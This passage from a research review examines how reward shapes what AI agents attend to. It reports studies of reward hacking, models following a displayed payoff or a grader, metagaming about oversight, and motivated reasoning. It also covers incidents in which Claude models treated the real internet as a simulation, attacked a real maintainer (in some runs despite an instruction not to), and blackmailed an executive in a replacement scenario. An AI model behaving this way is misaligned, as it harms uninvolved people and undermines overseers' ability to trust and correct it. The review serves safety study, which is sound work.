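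The reward model had agreed with 75% to 97% of the held-out labels. This accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would score the planner's proposals, because a planner can find plans unlike any in the labelled data. Bakshi and Bose's safest remedy used 100 ranked pairs of those proposals to estimate the scoring error, then limited how strongly the planner could favour high-scoring plans. On two tasks, this kept 86% to 94% of the starting policy's return, so the starting policy would still have done better without any search.

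Overestimated returns can come from the value function rather than the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all of them overestimated their returns by about 2 points. The study attributes this shared overestimate to a value function whose training deliberately favoured high estimates. A planner that followed the model's gradients overestimated slightly more than the others when planning further ahead. When the researchers combined it with random sampling of plans, they found no evidence that the combination exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

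### Replacing the input

An agent that can control its own sensors can also make outcomes look better than they are. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent that changes the agent's observations however the agent chooses. If the reward is part of the observation, an agent that maximises this signal can use the box to keep it at its maximum value of 1.

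Ring and Orseau calculate that such an agent will use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the agent must be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Here the falsehood is in the input. The orchard robot could feed itself a reward of 1 while its camera showed an empty basket. It could correctly believe that the basket was empty and correctly estimate the coming reward signal. Ring and Orseau note that this agent can keep reasoning and receiving information about the world. Two other agents in their analysis lose some of that information because they replace what they would have seen. One aims to see a certain goal achieved, and the other aims to predict its observations correctly. A fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing about the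 outside world from observations it fabricates.

These arguments are about idealised agents that no computer could run and that are assumed to pursue the reward signal already. As Turner argued, training with reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should value the states of the world represented in its model rather than its observations. A robot that wants apples in the basket would then gain nothing from a false picture of a full basket. This requires an accurate model, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. The agent also remains vulnerable to the planning problem in the maze, where a long search favoured plans that the model overrated.

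## How trained language models notice payoffs and read evidence

In most reinforcement learning, reward adjusts an agent's weights but never appears among its inputs. Language model agents, however, can often see a stand-in for their reward, such as an account balance, a test score or a sales target. Training can therefore teach them to attend to the payoff itself, and can also affect how they read instructions and evidence that would keep them from getting it.

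### A payoff on the screen

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment that displays how much the model stands to gain. The trained models pursued the displayed payoff in new kinds of task, and sacrificed the real task to do so. When the researchers rewrote the display, the models followed the new version.

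The training tasks were harmless, involved money and had no safety content. Even so, a model that otherwise always chose the safe action chose an unsafe one whenever the display showed a payoff for it. When the researchers hid the display, the model went back to the safe action. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and families.

The controls rule out two simpler explanations. Models that never saw the display stayed honest, so practice on money tasks doesn't by itself make a model greedy. Models that did see it followed it when it changed, so they had not just memorised profitable actions. The return to safe behaviour suggests that training left the model's safe habits in place but taught it to give the display more weight.

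The behavior probably spreads to new tasks because one rule, "do whatever the display rewards most", works on all of them. Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task and earns full reward on each by following the display. Every task then strengthens that rule, but only the invoice tasks strengthen a rule for judging invoices on their merits.

Che and Wu call the effect *reward-channel addiction*, but a model that follows a cue because it was rewarded for doing so is not obviously addicted. Value-driven capture in people sets a stricter standard, because a colour that once signalled money keeps attracting attention after the money stops. Researchers could apply this standard by training the models further with a display that no longer predicts reward and measuring how long they keep following it. The models may also follow the display as an instruction, treating the number as a sign of what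 their operator wants. To tell whether a model is following the payoff or the operator's wishes, researchers need a test in which the two conflict.

### Reasoning about an unseen grader

A model may also look for a payoff it hasn't been shown. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning of its o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's story, and they counted how often it appeared in the model's written reasoning. In one test, the model had to submit private survey answers and then give a safety board a copy. In its reasoning, it considered whether a "hidden evaluation" might compare the copy with the original answers.

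During this stage, the share of responses in which the model suspected it was being tested for honest and safe behaviour rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of that kind, although training included no such tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The stakes did matter in another test, where the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level would block its release. Reasoning about the evaluation grew over training in this version, but not in one where scoring *below* that level would block release.

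Noticing a grader can change what a model does. Højmark and colleagues describe a checkpoint from late in training that was asked for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the effect isn't consistent. In the survey test, the model's rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started, even though the model came to reason more about oversight.

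Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reasons. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The test by Højmark and colleagues doesn't depend on written reasoning, because it compares how two copies with opposite beliefs about a grader behave:

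grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, other authority opposes f) − rate(grader opposes f, other authority prefers f)

Each rate is how often that copy's output has the feature f. One feature was the list comprehension, a compact alternative to a loop in Python. A model that simply favours list comprehensions might use them 80% of the time in both copies, for a gap of 0. A model that follows the grader might use them 90% of the time in one copy and 10% in the other, for a gap of 80 points. If the model follows the other authority, the gap is negative.

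The second authority helps rule out two other explanations. If researchers taught a single copy of the model that graders reward list comprehensions and it began to use more of them, it might have inferred that users want them too, or the training documents might just have made list comprehensions more prominent. In the two-copy design, the documents cover both styles and state that the user or OpenAI's leadership wants, or an invented EU law requires, the opposite of what the grader rewards.

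The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to *reward-hack*, or earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap for list comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This means that, on average, one copy used the feature at least 86% of the time and the other at most 14%. The gap grew far less in the model based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had taken up hacking less strongly.

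This check has a weakness, because reward hacking is not the same as following a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to skip difficult software tests without reasoning about how it is scored. They therefore also trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps indicated the authority it had been trained to favour. This check is better because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, although such strong, simple biases are probably easy to detect.

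The researchers also used the method to study honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but couldn't finish the task without it. One copy of the model learned that graders reward finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. These beliefs affected whether the model kept its promise far more in the late o3 checkpoint than in the early one.

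This study comes closest, among those on how models notice payoffs, to showing that training increased the grader's influence on a leading model. A general improvement in using learned facts would not explain the result, because the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. But the comparison can't show which rewards were responsible, because anything that happened between the early and late checkpoints could have contributed.

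### A principle read backwards

Training that favours one choice can also affect how a model interprets instructions to make another. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, to write out its reasoning before answering. In four of their five settings, the model recommended one of two options and was rewarded for choosing the safe, risky, immediate or delayed one, depending on the setting. In the fifth, it was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. In each of ten training rounds, the model produced 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring responses and away from the lowest-scoring ones.

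The researchers then gave the models about 60 new prompts per setting, with written principles that opposed the trained behaviour. As training progressed, the models disregarded the principles more often while arguing that they were following them.

In one example, the model had to choose between a garden that might contain hidden treasures or nothing, and a bamboo grove that was certain to contain several useful tools. One of its principles was to recommend the option with the highest potential reward, regardless of risk. The model trained to favour safety chose the grove and cited this principle in support, describing the highest potential reward as "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". It also claimed to satisfy a principle about accepting risk, saying it was willing to risk finding nothing in the garden, even though it had rejected the garden.

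The models learned a preference in training, and they misread principles when a prompt opposed that preference and asked for reasons. Weak reading skills can't fully explain this, because a model trained to take risks explained away the opposite principles. Reward also didn't directly teach the models to misread principles, since the principles appeared only in the test.

The prompts encouraged some of the misreading. In the four settings with two options, the model had to state its own preference first and then explain how each principle supported it. If the preference seemed to conflict with a principle, the model had to explain how its choice fulfilled the principle anyway. A person who followed these instructions would also write a one-sided defence. Howe and Carroll report that motivated reasoning still increased meaningfully, though less, when the model didn't have to state a preference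 first. The model's reasoning also deteriorated on harmful requests, where the prompt didn't include that step either.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and it often labelled genuine reasoning as motivated. When the safety-favouring model faced principles in favour of risk, almost 60% of its answers followed the principles after the first round of training, but the scorer rated only 45% of its responses as mostly genuine or better. After the second round, well above 40% of answers followed the principles, and the scorer gave that rating to 35%. An earlier scoring prompt missed 20% of the motivated reasoning. Changing the prompt seems to have shifted the scorer's criterion, so that it missed less motivated reasoning but raised more false alarms.

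In a small share of cases, the scorer also accepted a bad argument. In one, the principles favoured lasting value over quick gains, and the model had to choose between a fine sword now and a legendary one in a year. It chose the fine sword, arguing that the legendary one might not live up to its promise, and the scorer judged this correct. In such cases, the scorer recognised the answer as wrong when it saw it without the reasoning.

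### Looking for bias inside the network

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that the model favoured a conclusion in advance. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favoured answer A. They labelled the reasoning *motivated* if the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, *aligned* if the model would have given that answer anyway, and *resistant* if the model kept to a different answer. They set aside cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict these labels from a model's internal activity.

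Before a model wrote any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with a score of 65% to 82%. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random other case, so guessing would give 50%. After the reasoning was complete, the probes separated motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full text. The advantage was smaller for Llama, one of the three models.

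Another probe tracked which answer the hint had favoured. On one set of questions for the Qwen model, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, near the 25% chance level in the middle, and 95% near the end. At the end of the reasoning, probes could usually identify the hinted answer even when a model had rejected it, so a model can encode a hint without following it.

These experiments varied hints, not rewards, so they don't show that reward causes motivated reasoning. Some of the switches may also have been sensible, since an expert's opinion is evidence. In those cases, the fault is that the model presents the answer as the result of its own reasoning. The probes might also partly detect uncertainty, because a model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway. The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, which fits this explanation. Mirtaheri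 and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on. Applying the same method to Howe and Carroll's models before and after training would test whether reward produces the same internal signs.

### Taking the real internet for a simulation

Larger models have misread evidence in ways that had real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real.

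To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in 27%.

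The comparison isn't entirely fair. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model didn't have to comment. The original model also had a reason to expect a simulation. A model that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation shouldn't abandon that belief after one surprising output. But if each output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and the outputs are independent, seven of them multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷ = 128, which makes it more likely than not. In practice the outputs aren't independent, because a simulation good enough to imitate one real website might imitate others too.

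The trend over time is better evidence of bias. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and later to almost zero, even though signs that it was on the real internet kept accumulating. It jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the model's earlier work into a summary for the second time. The answers therefore seem to have depended more on the text the model had built up than on the evidence.

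There is also some evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 steps at which the model called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. If those descriptions are accurate, the model sometimes gave a false report rather than holding a false belief. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

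An internal research model showed a similar bias. It ran tests to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and counted 31% of the results as signs that it was. Separate copies of the model, which saw the results in isolation, counted 66%. When the researchers later suggested to the model that it had treated evidence for and against the internet being real unequally, it always at least partly agreed. These answers add little evidence of bias, because the question suggested them.

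Claude Opus 4.7 was instead mistaken about permission. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's systems. Its behaviour depended on that belief about permission, so adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it went ahead, from 69% to 67% of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, mostly reading without changing anything, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero.

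### Evidence that changed the answers but not the actions

With Mythos 5, correcting the false belief was often not enough. Anthropic edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from points in the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar for a separate incident in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real, uninvolved software maintainer during one of the institute's security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of this test.

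In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the institute's incident in a simulation. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, which they had edited. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Some copies of the model then carried on with the task, while others answered questions about it.

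| Investigators | What they added | What Mythos 5 said | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signs that the system was real | Noted that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11% | Went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before |
| Anthropic | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Not reported | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
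| Järviniemi and colleagues | 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real | Said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person | Continued the attack in every run |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | The same edits and an instruction not to attack | Not reported | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs |

After about four edits in the institute's replay, the model said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise, but its attack rate stayed the same throughout. A false belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar gaps between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested, but when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

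Another possible explanation is that the copies that attacked were busy with their task and never considered harm. The questions went to separate copies, and a question about harm makes a model consider it. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, so in many runs the model may have had the information and not used it. An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the maintainer, possibly because the model didn't have to work out what those facts implied.

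The timing of the information may matter as well. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Timing could help explain why a single line in the latest output worked in Anthropic's experiment while 16 edits to an earlier summary failed in the institute's, though the tasks and wording also differed.

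Järviniemi and colleagues also analysed the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 types that were clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model continue.

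This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a model arguing for the correct conclusion had plenty of valid arguments available. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, which a lack of ability doesn't explain. The researchers conclude that its reasoning probably favoured whatever allowed it to finish the task.

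### Whether reward was the cause

Reward for finishing tasks could plausibly produce such a bias, but neither investigation showed that it did. Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about training and call their evidence for this explanation relatively indirect. Anthropic, which had that information, found no definitive root cause.

Anthropic searched training episodes for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The share of such episodes fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training, and stayed roughly flat in most of the other models. If reward had been strengthening this habit, it would probably have become more common. Reward could still have played a role, because some rewards may have encouraged the habit while others discouraged it. Most of the cases were also mild, and it isn't clear how closely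 they relate to the severe bias in the incident.

In a small share of episodes, models justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or application was simulated. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. This habit would resemble that of the maze agent that ran to the corner where the cheese had always been, and it wouldn't require a model to favour convenient conclusions. It could explain why a model called the real internet simulated, but not why Mythos 5 carried on after acknowledging that its target might be real.

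The best evidence about reward comes from an experiment that reduced the bias. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued training it with additional environments that taught appropriate limits. In some environments of this kind, the task is impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the original checkpoint averaged about 5.2 in simulated tests. The version trained with the extra environments averaged 2.8, and the final Mythos 5, trained without them, averaged 4.1.

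This shows that changing what training rewards can make a model's reasoning less biased, but not that reward created the bias. The comparison also involves only one training run of each kind, and the bias fell in both.

Reward can affect how willing a model is to act recklessly. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In one simulated scenario, this variant attacked an outside organisation in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. Anthropic did not report whether the variant also read evidence in a more biased way.

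An incentive in the prompt immediately changed how the internal research model behaved. The model had begun to search beyond its assigned target after that target shut down. Researchers reran this part with instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every rerun. When the reruns started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. It may originally have kept going partly because stopping had not seemed acceptable, much as a model may guess because "I don't know" earns nothing. No weights changed in this experiment, so it shows how the model responded to the options it had, but not how training led it to respond that way.

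## Whether reward-driven salience requires affective states

Whether reward-driven salience requires affective states depends on what counts as affect. People might attribute desperation to someone who continues a task after learning that it could hurt a stranger, or greed to someone who lets a cash display decide everything. Trained models have done much the same things, but that doesn't show that these emotions, or anything like them, were involved.

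### Three meanings of "affect"

Affect can mean felt experience, such as what it is like to be afraid or in pain. Philosophers call such experiences *qualia*.

*Functional affect* is an internal state that evaluates the agent's situation as good or bad and, as a result, redirects its attention and action. In this sense, fear is whatever state responds to signs of danger and makes an animal watch the bushes, stop eating and get ready to run. The definition applies whether or not the state feels like anything. This definition fits *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, so a brain and a computer could be in the same state. Thomas (2025) points out in *Qualia Optimization* that functionalism implies nothing about experience without a further assumption.

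Finally, some people use "affect" to mean a *bare signal*, a number such as a reward or an estimate of future reward. The orchard robot has affect in this sense because it gets a point for a ripe apple.

Reward-driven salience might require affect while an agent is attending to something, or only earlier, while the agent is learning what to attend to. By definition, it requires a reward signal during learning, so the question is whether it requires anything more.

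### The argument that it needs nothing more

The argument starts with simple networks that show the effects. The Pong agents attended more to a second ball, and went for it, when hitting it earned points. Their networks are small enough for us to know that they work by multiplying and adding the brightness of pixels.

The next premise is that nothing in this process requires feeling. In REINFORCE, reward is only a number used to update the network's weights. If an engineer typed in the same numbers, the network would learn to attend to the same things.

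A full description of a person's neurons wouldn't mention feeling either, and people do feel, so the premise can't prove that the network feels nothing. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that the arithmetic already explains the salience. Anyone who still thinks that feeling is required has to say that feeling comes with arithmetic of this kind. Panpsychists, who regard consciousness as a basic property of matter, could accept that. On their view, however, some form of consciousness would be present whatever the network had learned, so it wouldn't explain why the network attends to one ball more than the other.

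The last premise is that salience persists when no reward is arriving. The driving agents and the maze agent that ran to the corner kept their habits after training ended, so salience doesn't require even a reward signal at the time. People who enjoyed winning money for finding red circles could have formed a habit because they felt the reward during training. A critic might say the same of the agents, but training leaves only changed weights in the network.

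These premises make a good case that reward-driven salience doesn't require felt experience or the bare signal. Their case against requiring functional affect is weaker, because a network with fixed weights could still contain a quantity that rises with danger and redirects attention. In the driving study, one agent's attention to other vehicles tended to rise with the risk of a collision. That might reflect a general danger state, which the researchers didn't look for, or just a response to nearby cars.

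A simpler case leaves no room for one. Suppose engineers train a classifier to say whether a photograph contains smoke, and they count a missed fire nine times as heavily as a false alarm. For each photograph, the training penalty is

L = −[9 · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if there is smoke and 0 if there isn't, and p is the probability that the classifier reports. If a share q of similar-looking photographs contain smoke, the average penalty is lowest at

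p = 9q / (9q + 1 − q)

The classifier learns to output a 50% probability of smoke for hazy scenes when one photograph in ten contains smoke, and 69% when one in five does. An alarm set to sound at 50% will therefore often go off for mist. If the classifier has limited capacity, the penalty can also affect which features it encodes, as reward did with the fruit eater's boundary.

A strong bias toward reporting danger requires neither feeling nor functional affect. The classifier reports smoke so often that a person who did the same might seem anxious, but it has no goals, takes no actions and stores nothing from one photograph to the next. Nothing can go well or badly for it, so it doesn't evaluate how it is doing.

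The classifier example doesn't show whether more flexible cases require affective states. A fixed weighting doesn't explain why rats short of sodium approached the salt lever before tasting salt again. Something about the rats' condition immediately changed how strongly the lever attracted them, which is close to what functional affect means.

### Is a value function already a kind of valence?

One reply to this argument is that many reinforcement learning agents already have affect, simply because they use a value function. On this view, valence is the evaluation of something as good or bad, and a value function evaluates situations in this way.

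The reply doesn't cover every case, because even if value is valence, salience can exist without it. REINFORCE can train a policy without a value function, and the smoke classifier has none. PPO needs its value estimates only during training, so engineers can delete the value output afterwards and the agent will act exactly as before.

The sign of a value also means very little. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that loses one point per step has a value of −10 if γ is 0.9. If its designers add two points to every step, the value becomes +10. If value were valence, this change would turn an unpleasant state into a pleasant one, even though the best policy stays the same.

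The prediction error δ from temporal-difference learning is a better candidate because, once the values have adjusted to the extra two points, the prediction errors are the same as before. Thomas considers the possibility that, if prediction errors play the role in artificial agents that dopamine plays in the brain, an agent with a positive error might have an experience like the one that goes with a rise in dopamine. Thomas makes clear that this also requires assuming that the agents have experiences at all and that similar states bring similar experiences.

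Equating prediction error with pleasure has some odd consequences. A rat that had learned to expect juice after a light would enjoy the light but not the juice, and an agent in a completely predictable world would feel neutral however good or bad that world was. Dopamine isn't a safe guide to pleasure either, since changing it altered rats' wanting but not their facial signs of liking. A deployed agent with fixed weights usually computes no prediction errors, so its learned salience can't depend on them.

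de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives another reason to keep these things apart. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number both to teach the agent and to define what it should aim for. de Font-Reaulx proposes that in animals a reward signal is only evidence about what the mind aims for, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less has revised an estimate without receiving a new reward. If this is right, it is a mistake to identify the signal with what is good for the agent. The theory describes value by how it regulates motivation, and doesn't require anyone to feel it.

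The reply that value is valence makes affect common in reinforcement learning by definition. But it also means that a short program with a table of numbers has affect, so having affect would no longer imply anything about feelings.

Some designers add emotion-like mechanisms to an agent's learned values. *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent in which a cue that predicts reward acquires positive valence. When the reward fails to come, the valence starts to fall. The drop triggers a low-level "anger" that briefly restores some of the valence, so the agent tries harder before giving up. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a missing reward only lowers the cue's value. The anger is closer to functional affect because it responds to how the agent is doing and redirects its effort. But other agents learn what to attend to without any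 such mechanism, so reward-driven salience does not require it.

### Emotions as patterns of salience

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gives one of the best reasons to think that salience and emotion are linked. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he describes emotions as patterns of salience that influence what a person attends to, which questions they ask and which conclusions seem worth drawing. Iago makes Othello jealous mainly by directing his attention, hinting at questions and letting Othello answer them. Once Othello is jealous, a missing handkerchief matters more to him than anything his wife says.

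De Sousa argues that a thinking creature needs something other than reasoning to first narrow down which facts it considers. Any situation involves countless facts, each with countless consequences, and examining them all to find the relevant ones would take forever. In people, he says, emotions do this narrowing.

This is a good argument that an agent needs some way of selecting before it reasons. Emotions can do this, but so can other mechanisms, such as a trained attention layer. The driving network divides its attention among 280 items without first working out which of them matter. Its task is fairly easy because its designers chose the items. A language model agent with a long record of earlier work has a harder task, but it also relies on learned attention.

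De Sousa could answer that anything that determines salience is an emotion, since he takes emotions to be patterns of salience. But emotions in his sense are temporary. The same handkerchief can be trivial one day and damning the next, whereas the smoke classifier's weighting never changes. An agent that switched between patterns of salience depending on how well it was doing would have functional affect, though it might not feel anything.

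In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient called Elliot, who had lost tissue at the front of his brain because of a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could think of sensible ways to deal with social problems. But he felt little emotion, even when looking at pictures of disasters, and he could no longer keep a job. He might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He seemed to have lost whatever normally makes some considerations stand out.

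Damasio proposes that experience attaches bodily signals, called *somatic markers*, to options, marking them as good or bad before the person has thought them through. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested this with a card game. Two of the decks pay $100 per card but bring large losses, so ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two pay $50 per card but bring smaller losses, so ten cards gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. Patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes didn't develop this response and kept choosing the bad decks.

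This evidence is stronger than a correlation between emotion and attention because brain damage removed both the bodily response and the good choices, but the role of feeling is still uncertain. Maia and McClelland (2004) found that healthy players usually knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing them, so the sweating might not have guided the choice. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, similar patients played about as well as healthy people, so the patients' main problem may have been difficulty giving up a first impression.

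A player could also succeed at the game without feelings. After ten cards from each deck, a program that calculates the average result per deck will show that two decks lose $25 per card and two gain $25. It can then choose correctly without a body. The results from Damasio's patients show how human brains weigh options, and perhaps that people can't weigh them well without affect, but they can't show that other systems have to do it the same way.

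### Desire as directed attention

Desire might seem to be a middle ground, since it is less obviously a feeling than fear but more than a number. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon says that a person has a desire in the *directed-attention sense* if their attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. For example, someone might keep going back to adverts for a new computer and noticing its advantages, while believing that their old one is fine.

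The orchard robot doesn't fit this description, because red patches draw its arm without appearing to it as reasons for anything. A language model could come closer. If researchers told one of the models trained in MoneyWorld to ignore the payoff display, and its written reasoning kept citing the payoff as a reason to act, its behaviour would match Scanlon's description. Whether the model has the desire depends on what it takes for a consideration to "seem" to count in favour of something. If the model only has to represent the consideration as a reason and give it weight, no feeling is needed, but if it must have a conscious thought, the original question remains.

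Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly argue instead, as Haas explains, that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. They compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, because people knew desire by its effects, including actions, thoughts and feelings, before anyone knew what it was. Since feelings are effects of desire, an agent could have the desire without them, just as a person can want something without being excited about it.

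It is harder to say which machines would qualify. In the orchard, an outside program counts the apples and supplies the reward, so the robot may not represent apples as rewarding. The homeostatic agent fits better because it calculates reward from its own bodily needs. But Schroeder and Arpaly explain their theory in terms of the brain's dopamine system. If that biology is essential to desire, as hydrogen is to water, no current machine has desires.

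The theory also implies that a robot stops desiring apples when its reward system is disconnected, even if it keeps picking them. Haas's own theory avoids this in some cases because it counts expected value as well as reward, so a robot with a working value function would still want to reach the next tree. Haas says this value is attributed "subpersonally", meaning by processes the agent need not be aware of, so this theory doesn't require feeling either. A robot with only a policy would want nothing on either theory, but red patches would still attract its arm, so reward-driven salience doesn't require desire as either theory defines it, let alone felt desire.

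### Emotion representations in language models

Language models contain something that resembles functional affect more closely than a value function does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity on the stories. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activity across all the emotions from the average for that one, and called the resulting pattern an *emotion vector*.

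The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 in an otherwise identical message. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing a programming test, and when it noticed how much of its token budget it had used.

Adding a vector to the model's activity, called *steering*, changed what the model did. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, cheating rose from about 5% with the same vector strongly subtracted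 to about 70% with it strongly added. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so a simple scale from good to bad doesn't explain the results.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these *functional emotions* and do not claim that the model feels them. The vectors also differ from human emotions in important ways. The model uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and they mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant, but the model can draw on earlier text, so it may be able to recreate a state when needed.

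Reward doesn't seem to be the main source of these representations. The vectors behaved similarly before the model was trained to be an assistant, although that training made gloomy and reflective ones more active and exuberant ones less active. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked as expected in all nine models tested, including five that had not been tuned to follow instructions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that steering also works across languages. Representing emotions would help a model predict human writing, whether or not anyone later trains it with reward.

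### Changing the emotion and checking what the model notices

Most of these experiments measured what a model said or did, not what it noticed. In two runs reported by Sofroniew and colleagues, a model had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, it tried several honest methods and then explained that the time limit was too strict. With the "desperate" vector added, it examined the test data, noticed that most of the lists were evenly spaced, and used a shortcut that would fail on other lists. Desperation may have directed its attention to the test's weakness, but these are two selected runs, and the unsteered model may also have noticed the pattern and chosen not to use it.

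Steering can also distort a model's account of its input. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked a model what it is like to help defraud elderly people, moderate steering with the "blissful" vector made it call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Stronger steering made it lose track of the fraud and talk about brightening someone's day. The researchers accept that strong steering may damage the model's perception of the input. They also found that "blissful" made the model prefer the steered activities and "hostile" made it avoid them. That experiment used the same high steering strength, so some of the change in preference could have come from the model misreading the activities.

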